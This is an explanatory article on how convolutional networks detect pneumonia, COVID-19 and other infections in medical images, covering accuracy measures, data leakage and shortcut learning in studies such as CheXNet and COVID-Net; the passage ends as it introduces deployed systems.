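# Convolutional neural networks for detecting infectious disease in medical images: how reliable they are and whether they can diagnose early

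## How a convolutional network reads a medical image, and how its accuracy is measured

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer program that learns from labelled images to recognise visual patterns. Medical interest in CNNs grew after 2012, when one named AlexNet did unexpectedly well in ImageNet, a public contest in recognising objects in everyday photographs. Since about 2017, researchers have trained CNNs to detect pneumonia, tuberculosis and COVID-19 on chest X-rays and CT scans (cross-sections of the body computed from X-rays). They have also trained them to detect malaria parasites in blood films, influenza in photographs of the throat, and mpox in photographs of the skin.

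The appeal of convolutional networks is mostly practical. Many places with a lot of tuberculosis or malaria have few people who can read an X-ray or a blood film. *MalariaNet* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a microscopist takes 20 to 30 minutes to read a single malaria slide. Developers tend to claim that their software matches a specialist, and some also claim that it finds the disease earlier than existing methods. Judging either claim requires knowing something about how a network arrives at its score, and more about how researchers chose the test images.

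### From pixels to a score

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. A CNN converts that grid into a score in stages, which Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional neural networks*, sort into three types of layer: convolution, pooling and fully connected.

Convolution uses a filter, a small grid of numbers that is typically three by three. The program lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each filter number by the pixel beneath it, adds up the nine products and writes the sum into a new grid, the feature map. Then it moves the filter along by one pixel and does the same again. Here is an invented scrap of image, with a bright vertical band on a dark background, and a filter to run over it:

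```
image                         filter
10  10  90  90  10  10        -1   0   1
10  10  90  90  10  10        -1   0   1
10  10  90  90  10  10        -1   0   1
10  10  90  90  10  10
```

In the top left corner the filter covers the columns 10, 10 and 90. Each row gives −10 + 0 + 90 = 80, and three rows give 240. One step to the right the columns are 10, 90 and 90, and the sum is again 240. After that the filter reaches the far side of the band, where the columns run from 90 down to 10, and the sum drops to −240. The full feature map is:

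```
240  240  -240  -240
240  240  -240  -240
```

This filter therefore detects edges where the image changes from dark to bright from left to right. On a patch of even grey it would give zero. Because the program uses the same nine numbers at every position, it can detect such an edge anywhere in the image. This is useful in medicine because a patch of pneumonia can appear anywhere in the lung.

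Next, the network replaces every negative number with zero, a step known as the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Max pooling then keeps only the largest number in each two-by-two block. This reduces the eight numbers above to two, 240 and 0, which indicate a strong dark-to-bright edge on the left and no such edge on the right. Pooling discards the edge's exact position, so small shifts in how the patient stood matter less.

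A real layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, each producing its own feature map. The next layer runs its filters over the whole stack of maps, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners or fine textures. Filters deeper in the network respond to larger and more complicated shapes.

The fully connected layer, at the end of the network, multiplies each remaining number by a weight and adds the results together with a constant. Suppose the weights for 240 and 0 are 0.01 and 0.02 and the constant is −1.4. The sum is 1.0. A final function, the sigmoid, converts any sum to a number between 0 and 1. Here it turns 1.0 into 0.73, which is the disease score. When a network must choose among several diagnoses, a related function, softmax, gives each one a score and makes the scores add up to 1. The disease score looks like a probability, but nothing so far guarantees that 73% of people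 with a score of 0.73 are ill.

### Training and transfer learning

A person could write the edge filter above by hand, but a CNN's filters and weights start out as more or less arbitrary numbers, which training adjusts.

Training needs images with labels, for instance "tuberculosis" or "no tuberculosis". For each image the program computes a score and then a loss, a number that measures how far the score is from the label. A common choice is cross-entropy, which for a healthy person is −ln(1 − score) and for an ill one −ln(score). If the scrap of image above came from a healthy person, the score of 0.73 costs a loss of 1.31. Had the person been ill, the loss would have been 0.31. The program next works out the gradient, meaning how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

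new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

For the weight of 0.01, the gradient is the error in the score times the number that the weight multiplies, which is 0.73 × 240, or about 175. With a learning rate of 0.00001, the weight falls to about 0.0082. This change alone lowers the score for this image from 0.73 to 0.64. A procedure called backpropagation carries the same calculation back through the earlier layers to adjust the numbers inside the filters. Repeated over thousands of images, these adjustments bring the scores closer to the labels.

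A network with millions of adjustable numbers can fit its training images too closely, memorising even their incidental details, and then do badly on new ones. This is called overfitting, and the best solution, according to Yamashita and colleagues, is more training data. Developers who cannot get more data often train the network on flipped, cropped and rotated versions of the images they have.

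Medical images with reliable labels are scarce and expensive, so most medical CNNs rely on transfer learning, in which developers adapt a network already trained on everyday photographs, usually ImageNet's 1.4 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Developers may keep all the network's filters and train only a new final classifier on medical images. More often in radiology, they also retrain some or all of the filters, which is called fine-tuning. The reasoning is that the early layers detect edges and other features common to all pictures, so they carry over to medical images, while the deeper layers need to change. Transfer learning lets a team build a working network from a few hundred X-rays, but it doesn't make those X-rays representative of a wider patient population.

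### What the network extracts

Radiologists and engineers say that the convolution and pooling layers "extract features". A feature is a pattern in the image, such as an edge, a texture or a shape, that the network has learned to detect. Extracting a feature means computing numbers that represent how strongly it appears and roughly where. Features are not necessarily medical findings, though the phrase can suggest that they are.

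Older software did work from medical findings. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes the M1000 ImageChecker, a program for reading mammograms that US regulators approved in 1998. Its engineers programmed it to look for clusters of at least three bright spots and for lines radiating from a common centre, because radiologists treat both as warning signs of breast cancer. A CNN has no such instructions. Its loss contains a score and a label but no term for lungs, parasites or anatomy, so any pattern that separates the labelled groups will lower it. If every tuberculosis X-ray in a training set came from one hospital, whose machine prints a small letter in the corner of the film, a filter that detects the letter would lower the loss just as a filter for lung cavities would, and probably faster, since the letter is sharp and always in the same place.

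A shortcut is a pattern of this sort, unrelated to the disease, that predicts the label in the training images. Networks built to detect a collapsed lung, for example, turned out to rely on the chest drains that doctors insert after diagnosing it. To look for shortcuts, researchers often draw a saliency map, which shows the parts of an image that most affected the network's score.

The same freedom could in principle be useful. DeGrave notes that networks can identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors find hard to do. So medical images hold information that specialists do not use. Some of it might be an early trace of disease, but it might equally be a feature that happens to correlate with the label, and only a well-chosen test can distinguish the two.

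Newer systems often use transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to one another, alongside convolution or instead of it. They learn from labels in the same way, and what follows also applies to them.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

The system flags a person as possibly diseased when their score reaches a cut-off that somebody has chosen. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag.

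Sensitivity and specificity trade off. If three ill people have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two healthy people have scores of 0.5 and 0.2, a cut-off of 0.3 catches all three ill people (100% sensitivity) but wrongly flags one of the two healthy people (50% specificity). Raising the cut-off to 0.6 increases specificity to 100% but lowers sensitivity to 67%.

Researchers often want one number that does not depend on the cut-off, so they plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it, the AUC, equals the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. In the example, the ill person scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an ill and a healthy person, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUC is useful for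 comparing systems, but a clinic has to work at one cut-off. Developers should fix that cut-off before they see the test results. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) point out in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that picking the best one afterwards inflates the figures, especially in small studies.

Neither sensitivity nor specificity answers the question a flagged patient will ask, which is how likely it is that they are ill. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease. It depends on prevalence, the share of the people tested who are ill:

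positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each, and 1,000 people take the test.

| Share of people who are ill | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 450 of 500 = 90% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 9 of 108 = about 8% |

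The software is identical in both rows, but in the second, eleven of every twelve people it flags are healthy because healthy people far outnumber ill ones. Raising the predictive value to 50% at that prevalence would require a specificity above 99%. This problem affects every proposal to screen people who feel well. Low prevalence also makes accuracy, the share of all people whom the system classifies correctly, a poor guide. If 1% of people are ill, a program that classifies everyone as healthy is 99% accurate but detects no cases.

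Many studies cannot measure the predictive value. In a case-control study, the researchers gather patients and healthy people separately, so the prevalence in the data depends on how many of each they choose to include.

### Whose images are in the test

Developers normally hold back some of their images from training and use them to test the finished network. Internal testing uses held-out images from the same source as the training images, while external testing uses images from a source not used in training, such as another hospital. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) recommends these terms and discourages the word "validation", which engineers use for tuning a network during development and doctors use for proving that it works.

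Internal testing is meaningful only if the held-out images are new to the network. Data leakage occurs when information from the test images reaches the training. It usually happens when researchers split the images at random without regard to which patient they came from. One patient may supply dozens of CT slices or hundreds of blood cell images, and if some go into training and others into the test, the network is tested on the same body, scanner and stain it was trained on. The remedy is to split by patient, so that each person's images are all in either the training set or the test set.

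The effect of this choice varies widely between collections. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, trained one network design on collections of optical coherence tomography scans, which use light to picture thin layers of tissue, and split each collection both by image and by patient. On a set of 3,231 retina images from 45 people, accuracy was about 90% with a split by image and about 60% with a split by patient. On breast tissue the gap was only about four percentage points. Hou and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a widely used public collection of 27,558 blood cell images, all cut from about 200 malaria slides. Splitting by slide lowered their own network's accuracy from 97.1% to 95.6%. That drop alone could be due to variation between training runs, but accuracy fell for all eight network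 designs they tried.

These examples suggest that leakage does the most damage when the task is hard and there are few patients. The mistake persists. In a 2026 review of dental X-ray studies, *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, only four of sixteen publications confirmed that they had split their data by patient. Leakage can also happen in less obvious ways, such as when altered copies of one image end up on both sides of the split, or when developers use the test score to tune settings.

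Even a clean internal test leaves shortcuts undetected, because the held-out images contain the hospital's printed letter too. External testing can expose shortcuts, as well as errors caused by differences in machines and patients between hospitals. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, report that networks trained on images from particular hospitals or scanners often do worse on outside images. Yet high internal figures are still cited alone. Oladele, Alimi and Olugbara (2026), in *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection*, cite accuracies around 99% on a single public collection of eye scans, with no external test.

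As well as coming from elsewhere, the test images must come from the sort of people on whom doctors would use the system. Many studies fail to meet this requirement, without making any technical error, because obvious cases from a hospital ward and clear images from healthy volunteers are the easiest to collect. Pavlou and colleagues describe the result as "the sickest of the sick" set against the "healthiest of the healthy". Suppose a network flags 98% of advanced cases of a disease and 60% of mild ones. Its sensitivity is 98% on a test set of advanced cases, but 79% in a clinic where half the cases are mild and half are advanced. Specificity also falls when the people without the disease include smokers, patients with old scars and patients with some other lung infection.

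Other diagnostic tests show the same effect. Pavlou and colleagues cite an analysis of 184 studies of diagnostic tests, which found that case-control designs overestimated performance about threefold. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a 2006 analysis of 487 studies, found the highest estimates in studies that compared severe cases with healthy people. Their diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive test among the ill divided by the odds among the healthy, was 4.9 times as high as in studies without that design. A fivefold difference is roughly the gap between a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity and a test with 80% for both. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 0.6 to 37.3 times, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

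*A systematic review of the diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-based computer programs* (Harris, Qi and colleagues, 2019) found that tuberculosis software had a median AUC of 0.88 in studies that mainly described how to build a program and 0.75 in studies that evaluated a finished one. Of the 40 studies in the first group, 32 trained and tested on the same databases or did not report whether they did. The two groups also differed in software and patients, so the gap cannot be attributed to any single flaw.

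### What counts as the truth

Calculating any of the figures so far requires knowing who was really ill. Researchers measure accuracy against a reference standard, the test or judgement they take as the truth. Tejani and colleagues prefer this term to "ground truth" because the label may itself be uncertain.

In most studies that built networks to detect tuberculosis, the reference standard was a person reading the same X-ray. Human readers disagree with one another and miss cases, so Harris and colleagues considered this standard a possible source of bias, compared with a laboratory test for the bacterium in sputum. It is also a problem for claims of early diagnosis, because a network that detects disease before the radiologist can will be marked wrong each time.

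The standard laboratory test for COVID-19, RT-PCR, detects the virus's genetic material and can miss an early infection. When researchers judge scans against RT-PCR, a scan that correctly shows disease in such a patient counts as a false alarm. They can reduce this problem by combining several tests or by following patients to see what happens to them.

Measured accuracy also depends on who gets the reference test. Suppose 100 people in a village have tuberculosis, the software flags 90 of them, and only flagged people give sputum. The ten it missed are never counted as cases, so the measured sensitivity is 100% instead of 90%. Avoiding this error, called verification bias, requires testing at least a sample of the people the software cleared.

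### Four meanings of "early"

"Early diagnosis" can refer to at least four different achievements, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

A network may give its result before the laboratory does simply because a scan is ready in an hour and a swab takes a day. Showing this benefit requires an ordinary accuracy study in the patients who actually come in for care, and a record of the time saved. A stronger claim is that the network can detect disease in an image while the laboratory test is still negative. Testing this requires scanning and swabbing patients at about the same time, then repeating the swab for everyone whose first was negative. Researchers can then count how many of the patients the network flagged despite a negative first swab later tested positive, and how many never did. Leaving out those who never did would hide the network's false alarms.

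Detecting a disease before symptoms means finding it in people who feel well. A study of early detection therefore has to recruit people without symptoms, including those with and without the disease in the proportions in which they occur, and give the reference test both to those the network flags and to those it clears. Results from patients who came in with complaints do not apply to people without symptoms. Pavlou and colleagues mention a review of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of women with symptoms than in studies of women without. Early disease is also harder to see. Oladele and colleagues note that the first signs of diabetic eye disease are tiny, faint and few, so screening is most valuable at a stage when networks have difficulty detecting the disease. Low prevalence also reduces the predictive value of a positive result.

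A claim that a network can find disease before it exists is a prediction. To test it, researchers must take images of people whom a good reference test has shown to be free of the disease, follow them for months or years, and compare how many fall ill among those with high and low scores. The result is a risk over a stated period, such as 3% within two years for people with high scores and 0.5% for those with low scores. Researchers must also rule out that the first test missed disease that was already there, and that the score merely reflects age or old scars, which doctors could have taken into account without a network.

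Finally, "early" can mean at very low levels of infection. Dong and colleagues discuss a method that looks for changes in the nuclei of infected cells under a super-resolution microscope. They call it a potential tool for "ultra-early" diagnosis, which is still some way from a test on patients. Light malaria infections are hard to detect partly because so few cells are infected. If one red cell in 10,000 on a blood film is infected, a network that correctly clears 99% of healthy cells will raise about 100 false alarms for the one real parasite. A young parasite may also span only two to four pixels in the cropped cell images that such networks commonly use. Accuracy per cell is therefore a poor guide to how well a network detects light infections. Judging that requires sensitivity and specificity per patient, reported separately for each level of parasites in the blood and measured against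 a reference test more sensitive than the microscope.

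## Pneumonia and COVID-19 on chest X-rays: networks that learned the source of the image

Doctors diagnose pneumonia, a lung infection, partly from chest X-rays, where infected lung appears as a hazy white patch against the dark, air-filled lung around it. The patches are often faint, and several other conditions look similar. In November 2017, a group at Stanford University announced CheXNet, a network that they said detected pneumonia better than practising radiologists. Several of the COVID-19 networks described below reuse its design, its training images or both.

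### CheXNet and the four radiologists

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, started with a 121-layer network pretrained on ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned all of it on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A program had labeled the X-rays by searching the radiologists' written reports for mentions of 14 conditions, and nobody looked at the images to label them. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, describes this method as extracting keywords. X-rays were positive examples if the program found pneumonia in their reports, and negative examples otherwise.

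Such labels can depend on information that isn't in the image. A radiologist who knows that the patient has a fever and a cough can write "pneumonia", while one who knows nothing about the patient may call the same white patch "consolidation" or "infiltration". Only about 1.2% of the images in the collection were labeled pneumonia, so the developers weighted the loss to make each of these count roughly 80 times as much as each of the others.

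For the comparison with doctors they set aside 420 X-rays from patients who did not appear in the training set. Four Stanford radiologists, with between 4 and 28 years of experience, labelled each X-ray without any information about the patient. The team had no laboratory result to settle who really had pneumonia, so they scored the readers against one another. They compared the network's labels with those of each radiologist in turn, and each radiologist's labels with those of the three colleagues and the network. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity:

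F1 = 2 × (PPV × sensitivity) ÷ (PPV + sensitivity)

The network had an F1 score of 0.435, and the radiologists averaged 0.387. Both are low. A reader with an F1 of 0.435 might, for example, find 43.5% of the cases and be wrong about more than half of the people they flagged. One of the four radiologists scored slightly higher than the network, at 0.442. The 95% confidence interval for the network's lead over the radiologists' average ran from 0.005 to 0.084, which only just excludes zero.

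So the network agreed with a panel of radiologists slightly more than the panel's members agreed with one another (and with the network). This is a respectable result, but it doesn't show that the network detects pneumonia better than a radiologist in normal practice, who would normally know the patient's history and could ask for a side view. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite evidence that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need the side view. The comparison was also an internal test, because all 420 images came from the NIH collection.

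### The same design at three hospital systems

A year later Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well CheXNet's design worked away from home. They trained it on X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both, and kept 3,807 X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network purely for testing. The AUCs were:

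| Training images | Internal test | Other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | none | 0.815 |

Accuracy fell when the network moved between the NIH and Mount Sinai. The smaller drops in Indiana in the first two rows could be chance, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, but the drop in the third row is too large to be chance.

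The network in the third row, trained on pooled data from two hospitals, had an internal AUC of 0.931. When Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on the NIH's, about the same as the single-hospital networks. The pooled network outperformed them only when the test set combined images from both hospitals.

The reason is that 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Mount Sinai's rate was higher partly because most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. Its labelling program also counted a case whenever a radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility. As a result, about 92% of the pneumonia images in the mixed test set came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the images without pneumonia.

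A program that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have an AUC of about 0.86 for pneumonia, although it has no information about the lungs. The AUC is the probability that the program ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. In about 73% of such pairs, the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so the program ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and random guessing gets half of those right. Zech and colleagues calculated an exact value of 0.861.

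Zech and colleagues trained a network only to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The strongest clue was often the laterality marker, a metal letter that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show which side is left or right. Covering the markers would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suspect this is due to subtle differences in how each hospital takes, processes and compresses its images.

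Training and using a network at a single hospital does not remove the problem either. Another of their networks separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so the make of the machine was correlated with the diagnosis.

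The best evidence that networks exploit such information comes from an experiment in which only the frequency of pneumonia varied. Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% of each group had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how the cases were shared between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
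|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but it did no better on images from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases, so the apparent decline in the last column is less certain than the rise in the column before it. The gap between the two columns is still clear in every unbalanced group.

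One possible remedy is to train a network to ignore a known shortcut. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) tried this with view position, meaning whether the X-rays pass through the patient from front to back, as they usually do at the bedside, or from back to front. The resulting network did better at outside hospitals than a standard one. However, someone has to spot the shortcut first, and the Mount Sinai team noticed the reversed colours only after looking through the images by hand.

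### COVID-19 patients from one collection, everyone else from another

In the first months of the pandemic, laboratory tests were scarce but almost every hospital had an X-ray machine, so developers wanted to train networks to recognise COVID-19 on X-rays. Few hospitals had released X-rays of patients with the disease. The best-known public source was a repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, which collected images from figures in journal articles and from other websites. X-rays of people without COVID-19 were plentiful in older collections such as ChestX-ray14, so many teams combined images from both sources.

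The most prominent example is COVID-Net, a network that Wang, Lin and Wong (2020) designed specifically to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and released for free with its image collection, COVIDx. According to a later review, *Neural Networks for the Detection of COVID-19 and Other Diseases*, COVIDx held 13,975 images and the network classified 93.3% of the test images correctly.

In the Mount Sinai experiment, the most unequal groups had pneumonia rates of 9.9% and 0.1%. In these COVID-19 collections, one source supplied all of the positive cases and another nearly all of the negative ones. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as in the lettering, the contrast or the way patients stood, would separate the two classes almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested whether networks were exploiting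 such differences. They published the final version in 2021, and it is also a chapter of DeGrave's thesis, which has the fuller results.

They built two collections. The first followed the usual approach, combining 408 X-rays from the GitHub repository, about three quarters of them from COVID-19 patients, with all 112,120 from ChestX-ray14. The second was meant to be fairer. Its 1,596 positive images came from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, and its 96,270 negative images came from a single hospital in the same region, but from an earlier period. They trained a network with CheXNet's 121-layer design on each collection and tested each network on both.

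When trained on the first collection, the network had an AUC of 0.992 on images from the same collection and 0.76 on the Spanish images. When trained on the Spanish images, it had an AUC of 0.995 on images from that collection and 0.70 on the first. Since guessing gives 0.5, the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing when tested on images from the other collection. Drawing both classes from one region did not help.

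The design of the network made little difference. DeGrave and colleagues tried ten designs, including COVID-Net and two others built for COVID-19, one of which averages the scores of twenty networks. Six of the alternatives had internal AUCs of about 0.95 or higher and external AUCs between 0.57 and 0.80.

### Ruling out other explanations

A drop in performance at outside hospitals does not by itself prove that a network uses shortcuts, so the team considered other explanations. Large networks may be more prone to memorising quirks of their training data, but two much simpler models had the same drop. Having to predict 14 other conditions as well as COVID-19 might have hurt the network's performance, but a version that predicted only COVID-19 did no better.

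The third possibility was the most plausible. Images from journal articles tend to show obvious disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some Spanish patients who tested positive would have had normal-looking lungs. A network that correctly recognised COVID-19 pneumonia would miss those patients. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting a patient as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. A network trained on these labels scored 0.973 internally and 0.74 externally, so most of the gap remained.

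They then examined what the networks were responding to. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should. They also highlighted laterality markers, arrows that authors had drawn on published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not normally look for COVID-19 in any of those places.

A saliency map shows only what one network uses, and another network might use something else. To find out which differences in the images a network could use, DeGrave and colleagues trained two image-generating networks. One altered X-rays of people without COVID-19 until another program could not distinguish them from the positive images, and the other did the reverse. The generators therefore had to change whatever distinguished the two groups. They made the lungs whiter or darker, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed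 laterality markers and changed the brightness at the borders. When the team gave these altered X-rays to the original COVID-19 networks, the AUC measured against the patients' true status fell from 0.99 to between 0.11 and 0.14. An AUC that low means that the networks mostly gave higher COVID-19 scores to the altered X-rays of people without the disease than to those of people who had it.

The most direct evidence came from editing X-rays by hand. The team exchanged the laterality markers of one positive and one negative image. The network's estimate of the chance of COVID-19 in the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one in two, although the lungs were unchanged. In 1,000 trials, exchanging random patches of the same size had far less effect. In a second test, the team copied the shoulders in an X-ray of a patient without COVID-19 to the top corners, where shoulders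 usually appeared in the positive images. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose more than 600-fold. Both effects persisted when the team repeated the edits on 20 randomly chosen X-rays.

To remove the markers, DeGrave and colleagues cropped every image to its central 75% and retrained the networks, but performance at outside hospitals did not improve. They concluded that the images contain many redundant shortcuts, so a network that loses one will use the others. Zech and colleagues found that the hospital can be identified from most regions of an X-ray, which is consistent with this conclusion.

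These results also cast doubt on developers' earlier evidence that their networks did not rely on shortcuts. COVID-Net's developers had checked their network with a saliency method and published three images, none of which showed a shortcut. Other teams had published one to three images each. A few hand-picked images are too small a sample to reveal a shortcut that a network uses on only some images.

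### Shortcuts that pass an external test

External testing revealed that these networks relied on shortcuts, but DeGrave and colleagues argue that it can miss others. It detects a shortcut only if the misleading pattern differs between the training and test hospitals. The lettering of the markers did differ, so networks that relied on it failed. Some other patterns were the same, so external testing would miss a network's reliance on them.

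One of these is the patient's sex. X-rays of women made up 36% of the GitHub images and 44% of the NIH images. In the Spanish collection, they made up 43% of the positive images and 51% of the negative ones. A network that gave men slightly higher scores would therefore have gained accuracy in both collections. The team confirmed that their design could easily learn to recognise sex and view position from an X-ray, with AUCs of about 0.95 or more even on outside images. Patients' positioning also differed between positive and negative images in the same way in both collections.

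So even the external AUC of 0.70 to 0.76 may overstate how well the networks detect COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues concluded from several pieces of evidence that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of the disease, though they could not measure the share directly. Zech and colleagues had raised a similar concern about pneumonia. Doctors everywhere use portable machines for their sickest patients, so a network that gives portable X-rays higher scores might do well in tests at many hospitals and still add nothing to what the staff already know.

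Better data helped more than any change to the network. The Valencia researchers had also released X-rays of people who tested negative at the same hospitals during the same weeks as the positive cases. DeGrave reports that a network trained on this matched collection, about one twentieth the size of the earlier Spanish one, reached an external AUC of 0.80, up from 0.70. Its internal AUC was 0.79, so the internal test no longer overstated performance on outside images, though both figures were much lower than 0.99. Saliency maps showed less reliance on shortcuts in 19 of 21 randomly chosen images.

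### COVID-Net and four other networks on matched patients

Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, ran a similar check on five networks that other teams had proposed for diagnosing COVID-19, including COVID-Net. They compared a later version of COVIDx, in which all the negative images came from one source and the positive ones from five others, with a Spanish collection drawn from 11 medical centres in the Valencia region. For the Spanish images they accepted an X-ray only if the patient had taken an RT-PCR test on the same day. Each test set held 300 images with COVID-19 and 300 without. The sensitivities were:

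| Network | Trained and tested on COVIDx | Trained on COVIDx, tested on Spanish images | Trained and tested on Spanish images | Trained on Spanish images, tested on COVIDx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 85% | 44% | 71% | 72% |
| ResNet50 | 77% | 48% | 66% | 62% |
| InceptionV3 | 84% | 55% | 65% | 63% |
| DenseNet201 | 87% | 55% | 59% | 57% |
| COVID-Net | 77% | 41% | not tested | not tested |

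COVID-Net's positive predictive value, the share of people it flagged who had the disease, was 99% on its own test images. It fell to 55% on the Spanish patients, and flagging people in that test set at random would have given 50%.

Dhont and colleagues then tested whether the networks had learned to recognise the source of an image instead of COVID-19. They trained four networks with positives from COVIDx and negatives from Spain, then tested them with the sources reversed. The networks detected only 4% to 8% of the COVID-19 patients, as would be expected if they had learned to recognise the source. When the researchers swapped the training and test sources, the results were less extreme. The networks detected 42% to 80% of the patients, but 56% to 70% of the people they flagged did not have the disease.

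They also blacked out everything except the lungs, which removed all markers and lettering, and retrained the networks. On COVIDx the results hardly changed. Dhont and colleagues concluded that the networks recognized the source from overall pixel values, such as contrast and noise, and not from the text. This is consistent with the experiment in which exchanging markers greatly changed the score if networks use markers when they are there and the general look of the image when they are not. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, also cut out everything but the lungs and still found a strong bias from the source of the images.

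The last two columns of the table probably give a better idea of what these networks can do, and the results there are consistently poor. When Dhont and colleagues lowered the cut-off until the networks caught 90% of COVID-19 patients, as a screening programme might want, the positive predictive value on outside images was between 51% and 58%. Half of the test set was positive, so this is barely better than the 50% that flagging everyone would give. The disease itself is part of the difficulty, since people can test positive for the virus without any visible sign of it in their lungs. A few of the false alarms may also have been infections that RT-PCR missed.

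### Later patients at the same hospital

Even a network that had learned real signs of COVID-19 might become less accurate over time, because the virus mutated, vaccines made the illness milder, and hospitals changed whom they X-rayed. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (2023) tested for this at the University of Chicago, where researchers had developed a network on 9,860 patients from the first year of the pandemic. They had taken the positive and negative cases from the same institution, unlike the teams that relied on public collections.

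The title of their original paper referred to "early diagnosis", but the images were the first X-rays that patients had within two days after their first swab. The network could therefore be early only by producing a result before the laboratory did.

The network had an AUC of 0.76 in the original test on 1,972 patients and 0.67 on a new group of 5,893 patients, whose X-rays dated from March 2020 to January 2022. The new images came from the same institution, and the researchers selected and prepared them in the same way.

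The figures do not support the natural explanation that the disease had changed. When the team limited the new group to the 1,737 patients whose X-rays dated from the same period as the original test, the AUC was 0.66. It was 0.67 among unvaccinated patients, 0.67 for the original strain, 0.68 for Alpha and 0.71 for Delta. For Omicron it was 0.63, but with only 194 patients the true figure could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.71. The type of X-ray machine made no significant difference, and age, sex and the severity of disease on the image did not account for the drop.

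The researchers found that the original test set contained more cases that the network scored very high or very low, which suggests that the set was easier. They also suspect overfitting and think the original random division of patients may have been a lucky one. Small technical choices mattered as well. Without the step that cropped each image to the lungs, the AUC on the new patients was 0.58, and resizing the original images differently lowered the AUC of one version of the network from 0.78 to 0.69. The Chicago network lost about a third of its advantage over guessing on a fresh sample of patients from the same hospital and the same months, so the study did not isolate any loss of accuracy due to the changing pandemic.

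### Networks that reached hospitals

Some networks reached real patients. DeGrave mentions reports that hospitals were testing or already using systems similar to those in the audit, but does not name the systems. Three other studies describe specific systems.

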